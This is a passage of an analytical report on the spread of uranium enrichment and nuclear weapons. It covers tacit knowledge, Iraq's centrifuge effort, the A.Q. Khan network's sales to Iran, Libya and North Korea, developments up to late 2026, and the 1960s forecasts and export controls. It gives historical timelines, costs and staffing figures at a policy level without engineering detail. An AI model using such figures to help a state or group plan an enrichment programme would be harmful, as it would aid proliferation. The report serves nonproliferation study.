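### Tacit knowledge and management

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and says that nobody acquires experience by reading a scientific paper. If centrifuge work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, published reports would help a newcomer much less than Kemp supposes.

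*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known application of the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. It uses the historical record and the recollections of weapon designers to argue that the crucial knowledge is in people rather than in equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become "uninvented". A country that later wanted them would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

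This argument is about weapon design, which comes after enrichment. Applied to centrifuges, it predicts that a team with only documents would have to rediscover a good deal by trial and error. That happened, and teams working from Zippe's reports still got centrifuges running, though the Australians spent almost six years on it. The lack of tacit knowledge therefore seems to have slowed these teams rather than stopped them. Jenkins notes that Kemp accepts something similar about export controls, which can force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time on problems a supplier would have solved.

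In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument from individuals to organisations. She found that biological weapons programmes with plenty of money and staff fell short of their goals when secrecy, rivalry or poor organisation kept specialists from learning from one another. Her evidence applies to centrifuges only by analogy, because living organisms are less predictable than machines. The organisational problem may apply more directly, since building a cascade also requires metalworkers, chemists and control engineers to solve problems together.

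The political scientist Jacques Hymans sees management as the main factor in whether a nuclear weapons programme succeeds. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that programmes do well when leaders leave scientists to work as professionals, and that rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article from the same year, he counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about seventeen years.

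Hymans's figure of 17 years and Kemp's figure of 25 months measure different things. Hymans counts from the launch of a weapons project to a bomb, and he includes programmes that used plutonium. Kemp counts only the time to a producible centrifuge, and many of his cases had no weapons project. The later programmes in Hymans's count also faced export controls, sanctions and sometimes bombing, so bad management is not the only possible reason for the slowdown. Kemp himself told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that political and bureaucratic failings seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects such failings to stop only a small subset of future programmes, while Hymans thinks they are common among the states most likely to try.

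### Iraq

Iraq struggled to build centrifuges even though it had money, trained engineers and a determined government. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Kemp's chapter, the attack seems to have strengthened Iraq's nuclear ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges. Outsiders did not detect the centrifuge programme until Iraq disclosed it to IAEA inspectors after the 1991 war.

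The inspectors later concluded that Iraq began serious centrifuge work in 1987, after a diffusion project had made little progress. The Iraqi team first tried a machine like the American ones from the Second World War and got poor results. From 1988, German engineers with experience in the European centrifuge industry provided designs and advice, and by 1990 the Iraqis were running individual machines in tests. They had no working cascade when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

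Iraq is the best single case against the view that any state can build centrifuges without outside help. Kemp agrees with much of this argument. He names Iraq and South Africa as the only two programmes in which foreign assistance was technically sound and came early enough to bring forward a useful capability. In both, the helpers were experienced German engineers. He leaves Iraq off his list of programmes that had succeeded before foreign help arrived, or "would almost certainly have been successful" without it.

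But a lack of outside knowledge does not fully explain Iraq's difficulties. Zippe's reports had been public for more than twenty-five years when the Iraqis started, and the team still began with a type of machine that had already failed in America. After more than three years, two of them with expert help, it had achieved less than the Union Carbide team had in fifteen months. War cut the programme short, so nobody can say how long a cascade would have taken. The slow progress is easier to explain by how the state chose and ran its projects than by any unusual difficulty in the machine, which fits both Hymans's account and the exception Kemp allows.

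Other cases give less clear evidence. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, states flatly that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* attributes Pakistan's buying network to the country's lack of expertise and technology. Kemp argues that Pakistan and Iran already had programmes before help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Everyone agrees that these states bought abroad, so Kemp's "almost certainly" is a judgement about programmes that never had to finish unaided.

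### Machine, cascade and weapon

Much of the disagreement disappears once the different achievements are set side by side.

| Achievement | Case | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ready for mass production | Average of Kemp's unaided programmes | 25 months | 10 to 20 engineers |
| Working cascade | Union Carbide team | 15 months | Up to 15 |
| Working cascade | Australia | Almost 6 years | Up to 6 |
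| First weapon (1960 forecast) | Industrial country | 5 years | 400 to 1,300 builders at peak |
| First weapon (1960 forecast) | Non-industrial country, with help | 8 years | 600 to 1,800 builders at peak |

Kemp's average and Union Carbide's 1960 forecast are compatible. A country that spent two years developing the machine, a year making copies and another year or two installing them and producing enough uranium would take roughly the five years forecast for an industrial state. The two sources differ much more about labour. Even for the cheaper design, Union Carbide expected 400 construction workers at the peak and 160 people to run the plant, while Kemp puts the total at a few dozen. Union Carbide acknowledged that it was guessing about operations, since nobody knew how reliable the machines would be, and recommended extra staff for that reason.

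A more technical disagreement is about the original Zippe machine. The 1964 study included it only for comparison and judged it unfeasible even for a plant making one weapon's worth of material a year. Kemp considers machines of this type good enough, and he can point to the Soviet Union, which opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957 and equipped large plants with them. The Soviet experience shows that the machine worked, but the Soviet state had enormous resources and already had the bomb, so a small newcomer might not be able to keep thousands of them running.

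In 1960 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission thought that twenty to thirty countries besides the United States and West Germany had the skills to develop the technology. Kemp later counted twenty that acquired it, which is close to that forecast. The forecast that intermediate countries would need some outside help also held up well. Brazil bought German machines in the 1950s and seems to have had help from German engineers later, and Israel had students in America. Pakistan, which the 1964 study placed in the lowest group, enriched uranium with stolen European designs and imported equipment, much as the study had expected.

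The forecasts of the time to a first weapon have hardly been tested. Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries that developed centrifuges did not go on to build weapons. The Soviet Union and China had the bomb before they had centrifuge plants, and India and Israel used plutonium for their first weapons. Only Pakistan used centrifuges to make the material for its first bomb, and it had outside help.

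## What did the A.Q. Khan network sell, and what did its buyers achieve?

Pakistan's outside help came from designs A.Q. Khan stole in the Netherlands and parts the government bought in Europe. Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and, by most accounts, North Korea. Iran and North Korea built lasting enrichment programmes, although both took many years and did much of the work themselves. Libya ordered a nearly complete plant, reportedly for $100 million or more, but never enriched any uranium.

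### From the Netherlands to Kahuta

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan first visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He had no official clearance, but his employers agreed to that visit and to many later ones.

India carried out its first nuclear test in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year he got the job of translating documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and had the documents to himself for 16 days. Dutch intelligence was already watching him because he kept asking about matters outside his work. His employers moved him away from enrichment in October 1975. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact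 details for nearly 100 suppliers.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints. Pakistan had started buying from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975. These companies already made parts for European plants, so Pakistan could build centrifuges before its own industry could make every component.

Khan fell out with Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission within months, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory with full control over enrichment. The laboratory adapted its first centrifuge, the P-1, from the G-1. Its plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and it tested its first bombs in May 1998.

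Foreign governments could have interfered more. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, because they wanted to keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning about Kahuta, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan too much to impose serious sanctions. Pakistan therefore faced few political consequences while its programme was most vulnerable.

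### From buying to selling

Khan's laboratory then developed the P-2, a faster centrifuge adapted from the G-2, and no longer needed its stock of P-1 parts. Around the same time, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was still buying only for Pakistan.

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes Khan's business as a mix of state and private suppliers. Iran and North Korea mostly received designs and second-hand Pakistani machines. Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required roughly a million parts at about 100 per machine. Khan could not fill that order from Pakistan's surplus, so the network turned to private manufacturers.

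The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, lists companies and other suppliers in thirteen countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Japan, but traces the centrifuge know-how to a single source. Intermediaries coordinated the orders and subcontracted the manufacturing. One intermediary, B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman and Khan's chief lieutenant, signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian company in December 2001 for 25,000 components. The company later acknowledged making the parts but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

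Private firms gave the network manufacturing capacity that a government laboratory could not spare. Each firm made parts to someone else's drawings, so none had to know how to build a whole centrifuge. But this meant the customer depended on a few organisers to make sure every part arrived and fitted.

The Malaysian contract works out at $520 per component. At that price, a million parts for the Libyan plant would cost $520 million, far more than Libya reportedly paid. Either the Malaysian parts were among the most expensive or the reported price did not cover the whole order.

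### How much the Pakistani state knew

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying that he had started the transfers himself, and President Pervez Musharraf soon pardoned him. The government maintains that Khan acted without its knowledge. But Khan has also claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew of a deal to exchange enrichment technology for North Korean missiles, which Karamat denies. Khan's two statements can both be true only if others learned about transfers he had begun.

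Some circumstantial evidence suggests that officials knew about Khan's dealings. His laboratory belonged to the state, and military personnel from it travelled with him to North Korea. In 1999 the government published a notice about procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Musharraf has admitted that suspicions about Khan's dealings were a critical reason for forcing him to retire in March 2001, almost three years before Khan confessed.

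The state's interest also varied by customer. Pakistan got North Korean help with its Ghauri missile, and a barter deal would have been attractive in 1996 because the country was short of foreign currency. The motive for the Libyan deal seems to have been Khan's own profit. Official involvement is therefore most plausible in the North Korean deal and least plausible in the Libyan one. The largest shipments to Libya began in December 2002, well after Khan had lost his position, which suggests that the network could by then operate without his laboratory.

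### The customers

| Customer | What the network delivered | When | Reported price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and parts of two P-1s, then more P-1 parts and P-2 drawings | 1987; 1994–1996 | About $3 million for the parts delivered in the 1990s | Working machines by the end of the 1990s and a lasting programme |
| Libya | 20 assembled P-1s, parts for 200 more, two P-2s, many P-2 parts and bomb design documents | 1997–2003 | $100 million to $200 million | One successful machine test, no complete cascade, no enriched uranium |
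| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment | Around 2000, exact dates uncertain | Possibly missile technology | About 2,000 machines apparently running by 2010, several plants by 2026 |
| Iraq | Nothing; Khan apparently offered a bomb design and help with enrichment | Offer in 1990 | Unknown | Iraq declined |

Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. According to Iran's account in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), it could not obtain fuel-cycle plants abroad, apart from uranium conversion technology from China, so in the mid-1980s it decided to look for enrichment technology on the black market. The IAEA (2006) describes a handwritten offer from 1987 that covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran says it received only drawings and some parts of two machines.

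By its own account, Iran then assigned just three researchers to the work until 1993, and they did not ask the network for help with their technical problems. More P-1 parts arrived between 1994 and 1996. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), Libya's equipment was stuck in a Dubai warehouse after the United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992. The network may have sold Libya's undelivered parts to Iran.

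In 1996 the network gave Iran a set of P-2 drawings to compensate for the poor quality of the parts. Iran did not start work on the P-2 until 2002, because its atomic energy organisation still lacked the skills to make it. Tahir told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for its deliveries in the mid-1990s. Laufer described these deliveries as P-2 components in 2005, but in 2007 the IAEA said it had no credible evidence that Iran had obtained any P-2 parts in that period.

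Iran reported its first successful P-1 tests at the end of the 1990s. By November 2007 it was running 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, in eighteen cascades of 164.

Libya had started even earlier. A foreign expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never got a centrifuge to work. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984, and Libyan officials declined because they thought it was too demanding for their country's industry and scientists. They changed their minds and reached an agreement by 1991, then decided the information they had bought was not worth the price.

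The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya first told inspectors it had decided in 1995 to work with Khan, then revised its account after members of the network contradicted it. The IAEA was able to check Libya's statements about the later purchases against payment and shipping records, and found them consistent.

In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. It first tested a single machine successfully in October 2000. Technicians then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, which together would have used fewer than half of Libya's P-1s, including the unassembled ones. None of the cascades was complete in April 2002, when the government moved the equipment for security reasons.

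By then Libya had also ordered 10,000 P-2s, after receiving two samples in September 2000. Large quantities of parts started arriving in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a working P-2 from them. It also received documents on weapon design and about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon.

RUSI notes that much of the technology barely left its packing crates. That description fits the P-2 parts better than the P-1s, some of which Libya had installed. The price is uncertain. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, wrote that his agency believed Libya had paid $100 million, but when American officials mentioned that figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

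North Korea's purchases are the hardest to reconstruct. Pakistan began working with the country on missiles in 1992, and Khan visited at least 13 times. Laufer dates the suspected start of nuclear transfers to around 1997. They probably continued until 2003, though Pakistan says they stopped in 2001. RUSI reports that about two dozen centrifuges were delivered. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw what appeared to be about 2,000 operating centrifuges when he visited a North Korean plant in 2010. Khan's deliveries could have equipped little more than 1 percent of that plant, so if they mattered, it was mainly as models to copy.

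Iraq turned Khan down, apparently suspecting a sting. A memo that inspectors found in 1995 describes a late 1990 offer of a bomb design and support for an enrichment programme. Investigators could not establish whether the memo was authentic. If it was, the offer came a few months before the Gulf War, when German experts were already working on Iraq's centrifuges.

### The BBC China and the end of the network

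On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German ship sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where American and Italian authorities removed five containers. The cargo included parts for about 1,000 centrifuges and was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. The authorities missed another container of P-2 parts from the same ship. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the country's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, reported it to American intelligence and the IAEA.

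Western intelligence services already had informants inside the network. According to RUSI, the seizure gave the American and British governments physical proof that they could show Libya without exposing those sources. The two governments were negotiating with Qaddafi over his weapons programmes, which he publicly gave up in December 2003. The seizure strengthened their position in those talks, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to his decision.

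Libya then disclosed its foreign purchases to the IAEA, and Khan confessed less than two months later. He was pardoned, placed under house arrest, and died in 2021. In the twenty years after the seizure, no comparable network came to light. The IAEA was still worried in 2008 because much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Closing the network could not ensure that every copy had been found.

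### Iran's programme up to late 2026

Iran's engineers went well beyond what Khan had sold them, developing at least ten models of centrifuge by 2023. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates that a year earlier Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Those 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched them further, and it had already done nearly all of the enrichment work required.

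Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still had not seen it in November 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency's admission that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

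Diplomacy after the strikes achieved little. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. European powers then restored United Nations sanctions, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in November. Around that time Iranian officials said that damage to the country's plants had stopped it from enriching uranium, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports, but inspectors have had no way to check this.

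The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The most intense fighting died down in April, but the war did not end, and the two sides were exchanging strikes again in September. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association considers action by the council unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, voted against the referral (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

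In November the IAEA still could not verify the location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Since February, inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station. Before the second round of attacks, the agency and Western governments believed that most of the material enriched to 60 percent had survived the first round, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Diplomats think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan.

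Neither side showed much sign of compromising. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement on 18 November that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats stopped and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. The United States, France, Germany and Britain replied the next day that a country cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

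Satellite images from 24 November show a large underground site under construction between Isfahan and Natanz. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington think it may be a missile base but do not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to *ISIS* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

As far as outsiders can tell, the strikes damaged Iran's known plants much more than its ability to build new ones. Inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many machines Iran has or whether it is making more. Iran learned how centrifuges work over more than three decades, so it no longer needs a foreign supplier to explain them, and bombing its plants does not remove that knowledge.

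### North Korea's programme up to late 2026

North Korea's programme has kept growing without similar attacks. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and open sources. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had begun another extension of its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds that the agency had recently identified an additional enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Two other suspected sites are at Kangson and Kusong.

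South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment plants running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Nobody outside the country can confirm that number or the plants' output. But even the plant Hecker saw in 2010 was far larger than anything Khan is known to have supplied, and the later expansion came after his network closed.

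### What the transfers saved

How much time a transfer saved depends on what the country would have done alone, and Kemp's unaided programmes are the best available comparison. This comparison probably understates the value of outside help, because the states that turned to the black market may have been the ones that expected to struggle without it.

Pakistan enriched its first uranium less than 28 months after Khan came home. Kemp gives an average of 25 months for a machine, and Australia took almost six years for a cascade, so the theft saved Pakistan between nothing and about three and a half years. The 1964 Union Carbide study's estimate that an informed intermediate country would save two years falls within this range.

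But that study put Pakistan in its lowest group, the countries that would need outside help and about nine years to build a first weapon. Pakistan had enough material for a weapon roughly nine years after Khan founded his laboratory. The theft made the programme possible if Union Carbide was right that Pakistan needed outside help. If Kemp is right that Pakistan would have succeeded anyway, a reasonable estimate is that the theft shortened the programme by two or three years.

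Iran's record makes the transfers look less valuable. Iran needed about twelve years to get from its first drawings to a successful test, almost six times Kemp's average. It reported that three researchers worked from 1987 to 1993, or about 18 person-years. The IAEA found nothing to contradict that figure but lacked the information to confirm it. The Union Carbide team built a working cascade in at most 19 person-years, while Iran's team had drawings and sample parts and still could not build a reliable machine. The drawings may have saved Iran a year or two of design work, but it may have lost some of that time to the network's bad parts.

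The two-year figure in the 1964 study is little more than a guess for North Korea, because outsiders do not know when its centrifuge work began or how far it had progressed before Khan's machines arrived. Libya saved no time, since it never reached the result it was paying for.

The network saved its buyers little money. Assuming a person-year of engineering costs $200,000, the Union Carbide team's work would cost less than $4 million, about what Iran reportedly paid for parts in the mid-1990s. Buyers still had to pay for the plant itself, and Kemp estimates that even a very small one costs $20 million or more.

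Libya's order looks less extravagant per machine. Libya paid $100 million for 10,000 centrifuges and other equipment, or $10,000 per centrifuge. If the machines made up 37 percent of the cost, as Union Carbide assumed for its small plant, each cost $3,700. Allowing for inflation, this is two or three times what Degussa had asked for a much simpler machine in 1959. The price might have been reasonable for a complete plant, but Libya did not get one.

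### What the network could not supply

A lack of tacit knowledge can explain only part of Libya's failure. Tacit knowledge is supposed to pass between people who work together, yet after a foreign expert had worked alongside Libyan technicians for about a decade, they still had no operating centrifuge when he left. Libya seems to have had too few trained engineers and no organisation able to use what they learned. Its officials had worried about this when they refused Khan's first offer in 1984.

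Khan's network gave the successful buyers, Iran and North Korea, a starting point, but they did most of the remaining work themselves. They needed their own engineers and workshops to get from a few sample machines to thousands. Iran spent years learning to make reliable parts, and its government kept the programme going through the failures. According to RUSI, both countries also bought much of their equipment directly on the international market.

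Khan could not protect his customers from other governments. Pakistan escaped serious sanctions largely because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. Libya gave up its programme under foreign pressure before it had a working cascade. Iran mastered the technology but later lost at least three enrichment plants to bombing.

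## Why do so few states enrich uranium or build nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and about fourteen have uranium enrichment plants. In the 1960s American officials feared that fifteen or more countries would have nuclear weapons by 1975. Most of the countries they worried about could have afforded a weapons programme but decided against one because they had a powerful ally, strong opposition at home or no pressing need. Cost prevented some poorer states from building weapons, and it is a bigger reason why so few countries enrich uranium for fuel.

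### Current counts

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them, so ten states have built nuclear weapons.

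Countries that enrich uranium are harder to count because some plants are secret, tiny or damaged. A World Nuclear Association capacity table, with figures up to 2020, lists thirteen: Russia, China, the United States, France, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan and Iran. Adding North Korea makes fourteen, or thirteen without Iran, which says bomb damage has stopped its enrichment. Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan and Iran together had about a quarter of one percent of the listed capacity in 2020.

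Eight of the fourteen have nuclear weapons. The six that do not are Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Iran. Israel, the ninth nuclear power, is not among the fourteen.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) gave the best-known warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that by 1970 "there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4", and by 1975 "15 or 20". He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons.

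*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces this warning to a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow because the cost of the weapons "may come down by a factor of 2 to 5 times".

American intelligence agencies were more cautious. They named Sweden and India as countries that might start a programme in time to have usable weapons before 1971, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961). The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) identified eight countries with the resources to build nuclear weapons within a decade, but analysts believed that only China had started and only Israel was likely to follow soon.

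| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies | Sweden and India might have weapons before 1971 | Sweden never built any; India first tested in 1974 |
| February 1963 | McNamara | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel might have weapons by 1973 | China and Israel did; India and South Africa followed later |
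| March 1963 | Kennedy | 10 nuclear powers by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 by 1970, 7 by 1975, counting Israel |
| June 1963 | CIA and other agencies | Eight countries able to build weapons within a decade, two of them likely to try | The two likely countries, China and Israel, succeeded |
| January 1966 | Intelligence agencies | India likely to start in the next several years; Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa the likeliest to want weapons within a decade | All but Egypt eventually built them |

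Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban in August 1963, so his figures can't simply be treated as a failed forecast. The June 1963 estimate is also easy to misread, because a list of countries able to build weapons is much longer than a list of those likely to. Lavoy, who had a censored copy, presumed that its eight countries were the same as McNamara's, but the fuller text has Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

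### Ability and motive

The slow spread of nuclear weapons could be due to high cost, to most governments not wanting them, or to other governments stopping those that did. The 1963 documents help separate these explanations because officials estimated both ability and motive before they knew the outcome.

The CIA estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, or roughly $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion in 2025 money. A programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600 million to $700 million, so most of the cost of a small programme was in getting started. West Germany had already spent $385 million on civil nuclear work between 1956 and 1962, more than twice the cost of the minimal programme.

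Most of the programmes the analysts described would have used plutonium, which they called "a well marked trail". A state that found enrichment too expensive could therefore still have built a bomb. Even if enrichment had stayed very expensive, its cost alone could not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons.

McNamara's memorandum included a table of how soon each country could test a weapon and how much it wanted one. Lavoy reproduces the table, and the version here adds a last column showing what happened.

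| Country | Estimated years to first test | Motivation, as rated in 1963 | Built weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Yes, tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Yes, undeclared |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Yes, tested in 1974 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No |
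| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No |
| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No |

Motive predicted the outcome better than ability did. Canada could have tested sooner than any country except China, but it never tried. Of the three countries with at least "moderate to high" motivation, China and Israel built weapons, while Egypt lacked the means. India is a partial exception, but officials had said its motivation would depend on China, which tested a weapon the following year. Ten countries are too few for a statistical test, and the ratings were officials' guesses.

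### Secrecy and export controls

The United States tried to restrict centrifuges even before they worked well. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three small machines from a German company. The Allied authorities who still governed West Germany refused after the State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests" (Burr 2015, citing declassified records). The machines would have needed many years to make enough material for a bomb. Brazil got them a few years later, once West Germany controlled its own exports.

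In 1960 the United States asked West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, as the British had already done. The Germans agreed that year and the Dutch early in 1961, under what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". German diplomats had worried that secrecy would make West Germany's neighbours suspect a weapons programme. Leaks to the press soon revealed the arrangement.

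Few of the officials involved expected secrecy to last. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that controls could "hold the line" only "for a while". British experts pointed out that a country could probably enrich uranium inefficiently using published information. Jacob Kistemaker, who headed the Dutch programme, said that practical know-how remained unpublished and might be the key to restricting the technology. McCone also proposed selling so much cheap American reactor fuel that countries without enrichment plants would have no reason to build them, though this would not have discouraged a government that wanted weapons.

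The agreement did not stop nine countries on Kemp's list from developing centrifuges after 1960, or Khan from stealing Urenco's designs, but it may have slowed the spread of better machines. According to Nextgov, Kemp accepts that controls still help with high-performance centrifuges and with other routes to a bomb.

Export controls widened after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on guidelines for exporting sensitive equipment. Members require buyers to protect the equipment from theft and not to pass it on without the exporter's permission. They also tell one another which customers they have refused, so a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier.

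Khan's customers got around these controls with false documents and front companies. In response, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, under which countries cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* counts 11 interceptions by mid-2005. The initiative gives governments no new legal powers and covers only commercial transport, so it would not have covered a Pakistani military aircraft seen loading missiles in North Korea in 2002. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports and make private trafficking a crime. Wood and colleagues consider it important but hard for poor countries to carry out.

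The timing of these measures limits how much they can explain. By 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, the world already had far fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy had feared. Classification was in force, but it did not cover plutonium, the material most of the candidates would have used. Export controls better explain delays since then, including the long programmes in Hymans's count. RUSI's commentary argues that the scale, complexity and expense of a weapons programme are more likely to stop a state than export controls are, but it does not separate expense from the other two.

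### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear power.

In 1963 the CIA predicted that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would restrain some countries that did not sign and strengthen opponents of the bomb inside others. It also expected China to refuse and doubted that France or Israel would join. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and Israel has never joined.

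The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries that did not want weapons gave up little by signing. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all joined and pursued secret nuclear work anyway. A committee appointed by President Johnson warned in its *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* (Office of the Historian) that other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The arms race went on for another two decades, but most treaty members kept their promise not to build weapons.

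IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, are meant to detect misuse early enough for other governments to respond, not to stop a state physically. Wood and colleagues explain that centrifuges make this difficult because a centrifuge plant holds very little gas at any moment and needs few stages. Its operators could therefore switch from making fuel to making weapons material within days, and diplomacy may take longer than that.

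The other problem is that secret centrifuge plants are hard to detect. They use little power, can look like ordinary industrial buildings, and leak almost nothing that outsiders could detect from a distance. Inspectors can check the sites a state declares, but they need intelligence or an informant to find a hidden one.

Wood and colleagues suggest storing enriched uranium away from the plant, in a chemical form that centrifuges cannot use, because a state that starts with enriched material can get a weapon about three times faster. They also suggest tracking natural uranium before it reaches any enrichment plant. They do not expect these measures to be enough and favour political agreements on which states may enrich.

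These weaknesses limit how much of states' restraint inspections can explain. A country with a large centrifuge plant could probably make weapons material before anyone stopped it. Germany and Japan have had such plants for decades without doing so, which suggests they have other reasons to abstain.

### Allies, norms and domestic politics

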